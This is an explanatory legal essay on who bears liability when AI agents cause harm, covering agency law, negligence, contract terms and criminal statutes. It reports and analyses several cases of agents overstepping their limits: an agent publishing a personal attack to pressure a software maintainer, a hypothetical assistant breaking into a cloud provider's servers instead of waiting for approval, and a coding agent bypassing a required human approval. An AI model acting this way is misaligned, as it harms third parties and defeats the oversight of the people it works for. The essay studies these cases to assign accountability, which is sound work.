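*Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did, so the agent can't create it merely by claiming to have it. The housing association received a message from the firm's address with the firm's signature. If it accepted the discount, the surveyors might have to honour it even though the manager had never agreed to one. The choice of tool matters because the same offer sent from an unknown address would have been much less convincing. An outsider who knows that he is dealing with software also has less reason to trust a strange offer from it.

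*Ratification* is consent after the event. If the housing association pays the reduced sum and the manager keeps it, knowing about the offer, she ratifies the deal. She generally needs to know the important facts, so seeing the payment on a bank statement isn't enough, although she may still be bound if she realizes that she doesn't know them and goes ahead anyway. The same reasoning applies to tools. If she reads in March that the agent has written a script that emails whole client folders, and she does nothing, her silence may ratify what the script has done. It is also evidence that she consents to the agent's using it in April.

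A real case shows how these rules can diverge. Yao recounts a March 2026 *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

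The agent had actual authority to contact people in Davos, but a request for meetings doesn't imply consent to a $31,000 payment. Whether it had apparent authority depends on what Heyneman did to make the other side think it could spend his money. Letting it write in his name is some evidence, though perhaps not enough for a payment that large. His later payment looks more like a new bargain than ratification, since he had already refused the original one.

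Apparent authority doesn't help the builder much, because it protects people who relied on the appearance of authority, and he relied on nothing the agent said. But the surveyors owed him a duty of confidentiality directly, so he can complain that they broke it, whatever authority the agent had.

### Why software fits the doctrine badly

The *Restatement* says that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent. It treats a program as an instrument of the people who use it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

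Actual authority depends on what the representative reasonably believes, but it's unclear what an AI agent believes or whether it believes anything. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions and settings. Apparent authority and ratification need less adaptation, because they depend on the outsider's belief and the principal's conduct.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody can sue an AI agent. When a human representative exceeds his authority, his principal and the outsider who relied on him can normally sue him, which gives him a reason to stay within his limits and gives them someone to recover the loss from. When an AI agent exceeds its authority, the loss has to fall on the operator, the outsider, or a company further upstream. Agency law wasn't designed to choose among them without a representative who could pay.

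Employers' liability may be a better model. It covers what employees do within the scope of their employment, which can include things the employer had forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway and caused damage. The company was liable because he was doing the job it had hired him to do, though badly. By analogy, an instruction to write only to clients wouldn't protect the surveyors if the agent ignored it while collecting an invoice. The usual justification also applies, since the firm gains from the work, chooses how to organize it, and can insure against the risk.

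But the employer pays for a wrong that the *employee* committed. An AI agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking there is no wrong for the surveyors to answer for. A court would have to ask whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have been liable. That seems a sensible test, but adopting it would extend the law, and the surveyors would have to pay even if they had been careful.

### What four courts decided

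*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract. B2C2 used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices. B2C2's program then used an emergency price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, which B2C2's director had written into the program. The exchange's software made other customers' accounts buy at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

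Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. The majority held that when a program is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. B2C2's director had not set the price in order to exploit a mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades as they happened. He was sure such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error.

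The surveyors' agent might buy ten laser levels that a website has priced at £12 instead of £1,200. The majority's approach depends on what a programmer knew about the price, but nobody programmed this purchase, and the manager knew nothing about it. The majority also did not decide how its rule applies to software that isn't deterministic. Under Lord Mance's approach, the seller can undo the sale because any reasonable buyer would have spotted the mistake. His approach suits AI agents better because it doesn't require finding a human who thought about the transaction.

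In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot on its website was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's statements even though another page of the site gave the correct rule. The decision therefore makes a business responsible for what its software tells customers. The tribunal did not consider what authority the chatbot had, whether a chatbot can commit a business to a contract, or what happens when the software harms someone who never dealt with it.

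In *Mobley v Workday*, the alleged agent was the company that sold the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. He claimed the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the tools had discriminated.

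A supplier that only carries out instructions is in a different position from one whose product takes over a decision its customer would otherwise make. If the surveyors' vendor sold a tool that decided which clients to pursue and how, the vendor would be closer to Workday than to an email service. But *Mobley* interprets the word "agent" in employment statutes, and those statutes cover only some kinds of harm.

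The fourth case concerns who acts when an AI agent visits a website. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's device communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

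In March 2026 the trial judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she held the user's permission did not replace Amazon's authorization. On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, lifted the ban. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read that word to mean a person. It considered the assistant a tool, however advanced, so the user had accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

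McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's limits on its ruling, which did not create a general regime for AI agents or decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including claims for compensation. The result also depended on the product's design, and might be different for an agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts Amazon from there. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, points out that if the user is the one who acts, Amazon might sue users instead.

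Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its complaint. At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 she had dismissed part of the suit and, without deciding who will win, allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

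The ruling on hacking also left Amazon free to rely on its contracts with its own customers. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Muse's users saw a notice saying that an unauthorized agent's access violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. A user who authorizes an agent to shop for her can therefore break her own agreement with a shop if the agent picks that shop. Her consent allows the agent to act for her but doesn't replace the consent of the website's owner.

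### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Agent providers also use contracts to say who is responsible. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the contract terms with the products. It draws on 121 documents on four coding agents, including 18 sets of terms and policies from seven providers, and follows the work through nine steps, from giving the agent a task to putting its code into use. An important step is the pull request, a proposal to change a project's code, which someone normally reviews, approves and merges into the project.

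Of the four products, Cursor shows the clearest mismatch between its terms and its documentation. The terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before using it, but the documentation describes a feature that evaluates code itself and records the result as an approval if the risk is below a threshold that a person has set. The other three handle merging differently. One bars its agent from merging its own pull request, one requires a person to step in when the agent runs in automatic mode, and one only advises a human check.

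Farrag and Saber also found no documented way to record whether users had carried out the check that the terms require. A log may record that someone submitted a review, but a review can consist of one click. Human approvals were weak evidence even before agents existed. Farrag and Saber cite an earlier study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which only 14% concerned defects.

Their paper is a preprint that covers what providers publish and doesn't show how developers behave. Claims that a document omits something are also easy to get wrong. Other readers checked eight such claims and refuted five. The mismatch at Cursor doesn't depend on such a claim, since both halves of it are in the company's own documents.

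There is a fair argument for making the customer responsible. The surveyors' firm knows which letters are confidential, and the vendor of its accounts assistant doesn't. A firm that accepts responsibility may also pay a lower price. But the argument holds only if the firm can do the checking. If the vendor advertises an assistant that collects debts overnight, but its terms require a person to read every message before it is sent, the firm can't use the product as advertised and comply with the terms.

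The terms don't bind the builder, because a contract generally imposes duties only on the people who agreed to it, and he never agreed to give up a claim against anyone. Farrag and Saber therefore limit their analysis to the provider and the user.

What terms can do is move the cost afterwards. Suppose the builder loses £40,000, and a court holds both the surveyors and the vendor liable for all of it. He may collect the whole sum from the vendor. If the surveyors promised to reimburse the vendor for such claims, the vendor can then try to recover the money from them, but if they are bankrupt, it bears the loss itself. (Some American bills would void certain waivers of liability between the parties as well.)

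The terms might still affect the builder's case as evidence. The vendor could argue that its instruction to review every message warned the surveyors. The builder could cite the same instruction to show that the vendor expected some messages to be wrong and sold a product that sent them anyway.

### Liability that depends on the interaction

Yao argues that courts should look at how the user and the system divided the work, rather than choosing one responsible party for AI harms in general. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans, without claiming that AI systems can really share one. Each kind of interaction then points to an existing legal rule:

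| Interaction | Example | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person controls each step | A calculator or a text editor | Product defects and warnings | The supplier answers for a defective tool |
| The person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means | The Davos agent | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer may be liable for dangerous means that the user didn't control |
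| The AI advises and the person acts | Lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Professional negligence and misrepresentation | It depends on whether the system made its uncertainty clear and whether the person checked |
| The AI abandons the person's goal | A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm | The frolic rule and strict product liability | The user is free of liability and the developer is liable |

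One incident can involve several of these, so Yao has the court classify the particular step that did the harm. It would put four questions to the log:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step in an ordinary means-to-end way?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and its permissions?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by affecting a third party or being irreversible?

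For the surveyors' letter, the answer to all four questions is yes, as long as the agent's declared scope covered outgoing email. The bookkeeper had set a goal, the letter was a means to it, the permissions allowed it, and nobody confirmed a message that exposed a third party. Under the control test, the bookkeeper isn't automatically liable, because the agent chose how to pursue her goal. Liability shifts to whoever built or deployed an agent that could send confidential letters to strangers without asking.

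I think this is the right result for the bookkeeper, but the control test is a risky way to reach it. A business usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's methods because the contractor is a separate person who can be sued, whereas an AI agent can't be. Applied literally, the test would also let operators reduce their liability by giving vague instructions, since an operator that says less about methods has less control over them.

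Yao partly deals with this problem by giving weight to deliberate choices. A user who knowingly puts an agent into autonomous mode after a proper warning may bear more of the fault, but Yao doesn't treat that choice as consent to everything that follows. If a system treats "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent damaging allegations about someone, he regards its design as defective unless it had specific warnings or limits, or checked with the user again. This preserves the difference between permission and authority, and leaves the operator responsible for a choice that made the harm easier.

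### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Yao's last example comes from matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026, the account crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a minor speed improvement. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request, which was clearly the work of an AI. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. It later published an apology.

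In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent also published its next steps in *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026). It planned to see whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and record future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

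The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, he called it a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. He said that he had neither started the post nor read it before publication, and he apologized. He also published SOUL.md, the file that described the agent's personality. From these accounts we can partly separate his words from the agent's:

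| Text or act | Who was behind it |
|---|---|
| The task of finding bugs, submitting fixes, answering comments and blogging | The operator |
| "Respond how you want" | The operator, in a message to the agent |
| "You should act more professional" | The operator, after the agent mentioned negative feedback |
| "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", in SOUL.md | Unknown |
| The post about Shambaugh | The agent, if the operator's account is true |

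In a passage that a Hacker News user quoted, the operator says he can't tell which version of the model added or changed some of the file's lines, including "Don't stand down". Early on, he connected the agent to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and he assumes the file drifted after that. This is a guess, and in the test by Liu and colleagues, a file that an agent had rewritten on Moltbook made agents harder to attack. A dated history of the file would have shown which lines he started with.

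The agent had permission to publish without review, and actual authority to blog and answer comments. It's doubtful that this authority extended to a personal attack. "Respond how you want" is very broad, but a junior employee who got that message from a manager wouldn't normally take it as approval to attack a named volunteer in public. The message would be better evidence of consent if the operator had sent it during this dispute.

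Apparent authority doesn't apply, because Shambaugh didn't know who the operator was and didn't rely on anything he had done. The case for ratification is somewhat better, since The Decoder notes that the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. If the operator knew about the post during that time, leaving the agent running suggests he accepted it. But he later apologised, and the agent had written in its own name without claiming to represent anyone.

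Who wrote "Don't stand down" makes only a limited difference to the operator's responsibility. If he wrote it, he told the agent to persist in arguments, which is some evidence that he consented to an angry reply. It isn't an instruction to attack anyone, though, and many sales managers say much the same to their staff. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file looked. If the agent added the line, it isn't evidence of what the operator wanted. But he still let the agent rewrite its own instructions, connected it to a site full of other agents' posts, and didn't track the changes, so the complaint against him would be more about carelessness than consent.

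Yao divides the incident into stages: the operator set a lawful goal, the agent drifted when it turned criticism into a personal attack, and it published the result without the confirmation that step needed. I'm not convinced that the attack was drift. It was a bad way to get code accepted, but it was connected to that goal, and the agent's plan to appeal to the other maintainers fits the same purpose. Only the campaign for AI contributors' rights looks like a new goal. Under Yao's own second question, the post was therefore mostly an unauthorized means, so the frolic rule shouldn't apply.

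Moving liability from the user to the deployer also changes little here, because OpenClaw is software that people install and run themselves. The man who gave the agent its task also deployed it. He chose its tools and chose to run it without an approval step. The makers of OpenClaw and the model's developer may share responsibility for what they made easy, but neither decided that this agent should run a blog without anyone reading the posts first.

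The operator's message about acting more professionally suggests that he didn't want the agent to be rude, and so that the attack went beyond what he had authorized. But the message can also be used against him, because it shows that he had heard about complaints and answered them with one sentence while leaving the agent free to publish.

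## Foreseeable harm and reasonable care

Someone who never authorised a harm may still have been careless about it, as MJ Rathbun's operator may have been. The usual legal claim in such cases is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them.

### The steps of a negligence claim

A claimant has to succeed at four steps, which IMDA describes as much the same in every country with a common-law system:

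1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. In Singapore, this requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship between the two, and no reason of policy against a duty.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. Causation: this failure caused the claimant's loss.
4. Remoteness: the loss was of a type that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

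The builder should succeed at the first step, because he was the surveyors' client and had written to them in confidence. The replays in which restricting the email account stopped every letter would help him with the third step. The second step is harder, because he must show that a reasonable office manager would have restricted the account.

The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for this in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A person is careless if she leaves out a precaution for which

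$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of that harm. Suppose the unrestricted account creates a one in 500 chance each year of a £40,000 loss, so that $P \times L$ is £80. Restricting it costs the manager £50 a year in time and inconvenience, so she was careless not to. Paying the bookkeeper £6,000 a year to read every message would be excessive.

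Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the true probability. If it were one in 1,000, the expected loss would fall to £40 and the manager would not have been careless. But the comparison shows why it is easier to demand cheap technical limits than constant supervision.

### Alice and the midnight class

IMDA's group tested these steps on a hypothetical case. Company Y sells an agent as a personal assistant for everyday jobs such as booking restaurants. Y warns in its terms that the agent may do unexpected things and that users remain responsible for its actions. Alice keeps a document with her name, phone number and credit card details with a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent a link to it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly said otherwise.

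One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent can't open the document because Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, so it breaks into Z's servers to get the data. The break-in causes further downtime at Z and exposes the documents of other customers, some of whom lose money to identity thieves. According to the agent's recorded reasoning, it would normally have asked Alice before taking such a high-impact action, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

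The group had doubts about the first step. Its members agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably damage Z, but Y had no particular relationship with Z or Z's customers, and a duty to all of them comes close to a duty to the whole world. In favor of a duty, companies release agents for use on a huge scale, and people already expect these companies to fix security flaws after release. Some members also argued that a party with more control over an agent should have its likely victims in mind. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that US Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for such third parties to sue AI developers.

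If a duty exists, each party's breach depends on what it could have done with the things it controlled:

| Party | What care could have required | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions; guardrails against illegal or harmful acts; disclosing how reliably it asks for confirmation | It can't anticipate every use of a general model |
| Tool supplier | Extra safeguards in the browser tool; disclosing their limits | The tool worked as intended |
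| Company Y | Testing for disobedience and illegal shortcuts; fixing what the tests reveal; ways for users to oversee the agent; disclosing remaining risks | Nobody has settled how many safeguards are enough |
| Alice | Telling the agent to ask first; monitoring it | Constant monitoring is a heavy burden |
| Cloud provider Z | Ordinary security; perhaps defences designed for agents | Z may not have expected or wanted agents on its system |
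| Z's other customers | Nothing | They controlled only where they kept their documents |

Members disagreed about how much to expect of the developer. Some would expect it to deal only with general risks, such as data leaks, and leave the rest to firms that know how they will use the model. Others would expect more, because the developer has the most control over the model's behaviour. The disagreement may not matter much here, because even the narrower view seems to cover the risk that an agent will try to break into a website. Any agent with a browser can do that, whether it is booking a class or ordering groceries.

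Y's main opportunity to prevent harm was to decide what the agent should do when nobody answers. Alice's instruction was only text given to the model, which could fail to follow it. An approval step in the scaffolding would be harder to bypass, but the scaffolding would have to recognise a break-in, which may look like ordinary clicking and typing. Y could have used a cruder rule that, once a service reported that it was down, blocked further requests to that service until the user replied. Alice might then have missed her class, but that would have been a minor loss. The rule would have failed, however, if the agent could have reached Z's servers through another address.

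Z is a claimant, but a court could reduce its compensation for contributory negligence if its own carelessness contributed to the loss. IMDA assumes that Z had industry-standard security. The group asked whether a company like Z should also keep agents out, for example with CAPTCHAs. The answer may depend on whether the company knows that agents use its service and wants them to. It would be strange to require CAPTCHAs of a business that had never dealt with an agent, but less so once a large share of its customers send one.

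### A tool that worked as intended

The browser tool's supplier has a stronger defence than the other companies that built or equipped the assistant, because the tool correctly carried out the actions the model selected and nobody used it without permission. The remaining complaint is that the supplier should have added something to stop the break-in.

IMDA's group thought this might depend on how the agent got in. If the agent used a website already known to be harmful, the supplier could have blacklisted that site. A blacklist wouldn't have helped if the agent went straight to Z, because Alice kept her document there and the agent had good reason to visit.

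The supplier also controls how often an agent may use the tool. If the agent tried 5,000 passwords in ten minutes, a rate limit would have stopped it, even if the supplier knew nothing about Alice or her class. If the agent instead exploited a hidden flaw with three ordinary-looking requests, the tool could hardly have distinguished them from a normal visit. So the same supplier may have taken reasonable care in the second case but not in the first.

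The claim that a tool "worked as intended" therefore addresses only one part of reasonable care, the supplier's duty to make the tool do what it promises. Reasonable care also covers patterns of use that the supplier can see and easily interrupt. The surveyors' email supplier had no comparable warning sign. It could see that a message was going to a new address, but businesses write to new addresses all the time.

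A supplier can also be careless about what its tool makes available. IMDA's working list includes tools that give more access than a task needs. If the browser tool had given the agent every password saved on Alice's computer when the agent needed only one, the supplier would have to defend that design even though the tool ran as programmed.

### The reasonable non-technical user

Negligence law usually applies the same standard to everyone who does a particular activity. In *Nettleship v Weston*, an English case from 1971, a learner driver had to meet the standard of a competent driver. Applied strictly, this approach might require Alice to supervise her agent as well as an experienced engineer would.

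The group instead proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", at least for a general-purpose agent sold to the public. This is still a single standard, but it reflects the people Y designed and marketed the product for. Dividing users by technical skill would be unwieldy, though the group noted that courts can adjust the standard to a person's position, as they do for executive and non-executive company directors.

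Alice did well by this standard. She repeated her instruction with every task and gave the agent examples of when to ask. A non-technical user would have no reason to expect an assistant for restaurant bookings to attack a cloud provider. Staying up to watch the agent would have defeated the purpose of using it, since she could then have booked the class herself. The agent's recorded reasoning also suggests that a stricter instruction would have made no difference, though such reasoning may not be accurate.

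A user could still fail to take reasonable care. If Alice had written "do whatever it takes and don't wake me", or had seen the agent guess a password the week before and said nothing, her lack of technical knowledge would be a poor excuse.

The lower standard hurts victims by leaving them one fewer person to sue, but it also lets them reasonably expect more of Y. A company that sells an agent to people who can't judge its technical risks has to make it safe for those people to use. The surveyors are in between. Their bookkeeper resembles Alice, but a court would probably expect more of the manager, who connected a business's confidential files to an email account.

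### Type of harm and manner of harm

Even a careless defendant pays only for harm of a foreseeable type. The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, and two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The boy won because burns were a foreseeable type of harm from a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could reasonably have foreseen the explosion that caused them.

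Singapore follows this rule, and IMDA illustrates it with a company that uses an agent to trade. The company may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will lose money somehow, if only through bad trades. On this view, the agent's surprising methods do not excuse the company.

The rule works only if we can say what counts as a type. A year after *Hughes*, the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A lid had fallen into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and the employer could have foreseen that a splash might burn someone. Instead, the lid reacted with the liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. He lost because the judges treated the eruption as a different sort of accident from a splash, even though his injury was also a burn.

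The Alice case allows the same choice:

| Description of the harm | Could Y have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody loses money | Yes, but this is true of almost any product |
| Somebody loses money because the agent gets access to data without permission | Probably, since it handles passwords and private documents |
| A personal assistant breaks into a cloud provider | Disputed; it might seem wildly out of proportion to the task |
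| Strangers suffer identity theft because a class opened at midnight during maintenance | No |

Some members of the group argued that unpredictability is itself foreseeable. They said that everybody in the industry knows agents find methods nobody planned, and that giving one a browser and little supervision is a choice, so those who make it should accept the consequences. But "something unexpected will happen" describes every possible accident. If foreseeing that were enough, no loss would be too remote and the fourth step would have no effect. Other members thought that foreseeability would remain a problem unless somebody defined the type of harm more narrowly.

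A reasonable compromise is to describe the harm at the level at which someone could have taken a precaution against it. For example, Y can test whether its agent tries to get around a barrier when it can't reach the user, which is the second or third description in the table, depending on how the barrier works. "Something unexpected" is too broad to guard against, and midnight classes are too specific for anyone to design a safeguard for. One objection is that remoteness then depends heavily on what counted as a breach, so it adds less as a separate limit on liability. It would still exclude harms unrelated to the missing precaution, such as a Z employee's car accident on the way to repair the server.

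An example from the group's own discussion is evidence that Y could have foreseen this much. A member described a real coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and released the fix. Alice's agent did the same thing for the same reason, but its workaround was much worse.

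Foreseeability also changes over time. The group met before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Cyprus Mail points out that if such breaches become more frequent, claimants will find it easier to argue that they are foreseeable. A company that released Alice's assistant in November would have trouble arguing that the break-in was unforeseeable.

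### Care for an agent that can extend itself

Suppose Alice's assistant can also write its own tools. In March, it writes a script that tries her other saved passwords whenever a login fails. The script is convenient and does no harm on her own accounts. In June, the assistant uses it on the page where Z's staff log in, and one of the passwords works. Y's tests in January could not have covered the script because it had not been written yet.

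Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before they deploy it, decide which actions need human approval, test the agent, and keep monitoring it in use. The guidance is voluntary, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation does. The same advice implies further precautions for an agent that extends itself.

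The operator or vendor should limit what the agent may adopt. For example, the agent might be allowed to install tools only from an approved list, without being able to add to the list or widen its own permissions. The scaffolding should enforce this limit, since some models ignored the written reminder that Liu and colleagues tested.

Someone should also review a new tool before the agent saves it. Reading every line may be too much work, so a reviewer could concentrate on tools that handle passwords, read confidential files, spend money or send information out. A competent reviewer would probably have asked why Alice's assistant needed to try passwords from other accounts.

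Agents can misuse sound tools, as they did in tests by Shao and colleagues, so review isn't enough. The agent also needs new tests after a significant change, such as a different model, a new tool that can send messages or spend money, or rewritten instructions. Y could keep a set of 50 simulated tasks, run them overnight, and compare the results with the last version's. One task could be a booking during which a cloud service is down and the user doesn't reply.

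Alice can't do any of this. The surveyors' manager can switch off installation from outside sources and look through a list of new tools, but she probably can't build simulated tests. Most of the work therefore falls to the vendor, which should also choose a cautious default. If the manager builds the agent herself from free software, nobody else has this job, and she may need to leave self-improvement off.

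Common practice is relevant to whether a vendor took reasonable care but doesn't settle it, even if other vendors also let their agents write and keep tools without review. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Most tugs didn't carry them, but Learned Hand, again the judge, held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

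### Lending a dangerous thing to someone unfit

American law has a more specific rule, called negligent entrustment, for people who supply things to others. If a man lends his car to an obviously drunk friend who then hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the owner under this rule. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely cited summary of American law, applies it to anyone who supplies a thing to a person he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way.

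An operator who connects a payment service to an agent that failed its safety tests resembles a car owner who gives his keys to someone unfit to drive. In both cases, the careless act is handing over control, and it matters whether the person knew the recipient was unfit. An operator who had read that a model adopts most malicious projects even after a warning would have reason to know that the model shouldn't install software unsupervised.

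But the cyclist can also sue the drunk driver, who is a person, whereas no one can sue the agent. Strictly, the operator is using two pieces of software together, not entrusting the payment service to anyone, and ordinary negligence already covers that. The *Restatement* rule also concerns physical harm, whereas the builder lost a contract and Z lost business. An agent's fitness can also change after the handover. If it was fit to use the email account in January but rewrote its tools in May, a rule that applies only at the handover doesn't cover the manager's failure to take the account back.

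The rule fits better one step earlier, when a supplier hands a powerful agent to an unfit operator, because both are people or companies, as the rule assumes. A vendor does much the same as the car's owner if it sells an agent that can attack computer systems to a customer who has told the vendor that he plans to run it on his neighbours' networks. The rule would be harder to apply to Y, because nothing about Alice suggested that she was unfit to use an assistant.

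### What criminal law adds

Breaking into someone's server can also be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American statute under which Amazon sued Perplexity, prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorization. It also lets a victim sue for compensation if the loss is at least $5,000, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly commit a crime. Alice could have gone to prison if she had broken into Z's servers herself, but she intended only to book a class, and neither Y nor the developer intended a break-in. Nobody can prosecute the agent, though it may in some sense have pursued access to the server deliberately.

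Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the Act when its agent breaks in without instructions. Law firms cited by Cyprus Mail say no court has decided how to establish intent in such a case. Prosecutors can't easily avoid the problem by accusing the company of helping, because, as Just Security explains, a person liable for helping with a crime must consciously take part in it, not merely be careless. Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under a similar California law, so a court may soon have to consider what a company must have known.

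Criminal law distinguishes several states of mind, and a developer's managers could have any of them:

| State of mind | Example | Enough for the current federal Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | They send the agent to break into Z | Yes |
| Knowledge | They see it breaking in and let it continue | Arguably |
| Recklessness | Their tests show that it breaks into systems when it can't reach the user, and they release it unchanged | Probably not |
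| Negligence | They never test for this, although a careful developer would | No |

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend criminal and civil liability further down this table. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes a separate test for each kind of defendant:

- An *operator* would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
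- A *developer* would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was capable of hacking.

The federal attorney general and the states' attorneys general could also ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing such offences.

The operator test doesn't make clear whether the agent or the operator must be reckless. If it's the agent, a court must decide what it means for software to ignore a risk, and a careful operator could be guilty because of the answer. If it's the operator, the test is familiar. Hawley's own description supports the second reading. In a newspaper article that MeriTalk summarised before the announcement, he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". The difference matters to Alice, who ran her agent knowingly but not recklessly.

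The developer test is strict in practice because developers of leading models routinely measure how well their models can hack, so they will nearly always know of the capability. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is the question of breach in negligence. Hawley's article had described criminal charges for companies that *know* their agents are capable of crimes. Adding "had reason to know" would let prosecutors charge a developer that should have known but didn't.

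One objection is that carelessness shouldn't make someone a criminal. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful, though they noted that some criminal statutes require only recklessness. Murphy has said the bill would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly or face prison. It seems harsh to imprison someone for misjudging what "reasonable safeguards" means when lawyers and engineers haven't agreed on it. Compensation for Z would need much less justification.

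RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the bill to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use one of its cars to get away. The comparison fits cases where a human hacker uses an agent as a tool, but not the case of Alice's assistant, which nobody was using to do harm. If a manufacturer's cars sometimes drove off and robbed banks by themselves, the manufacturer would have to account for those robberies.

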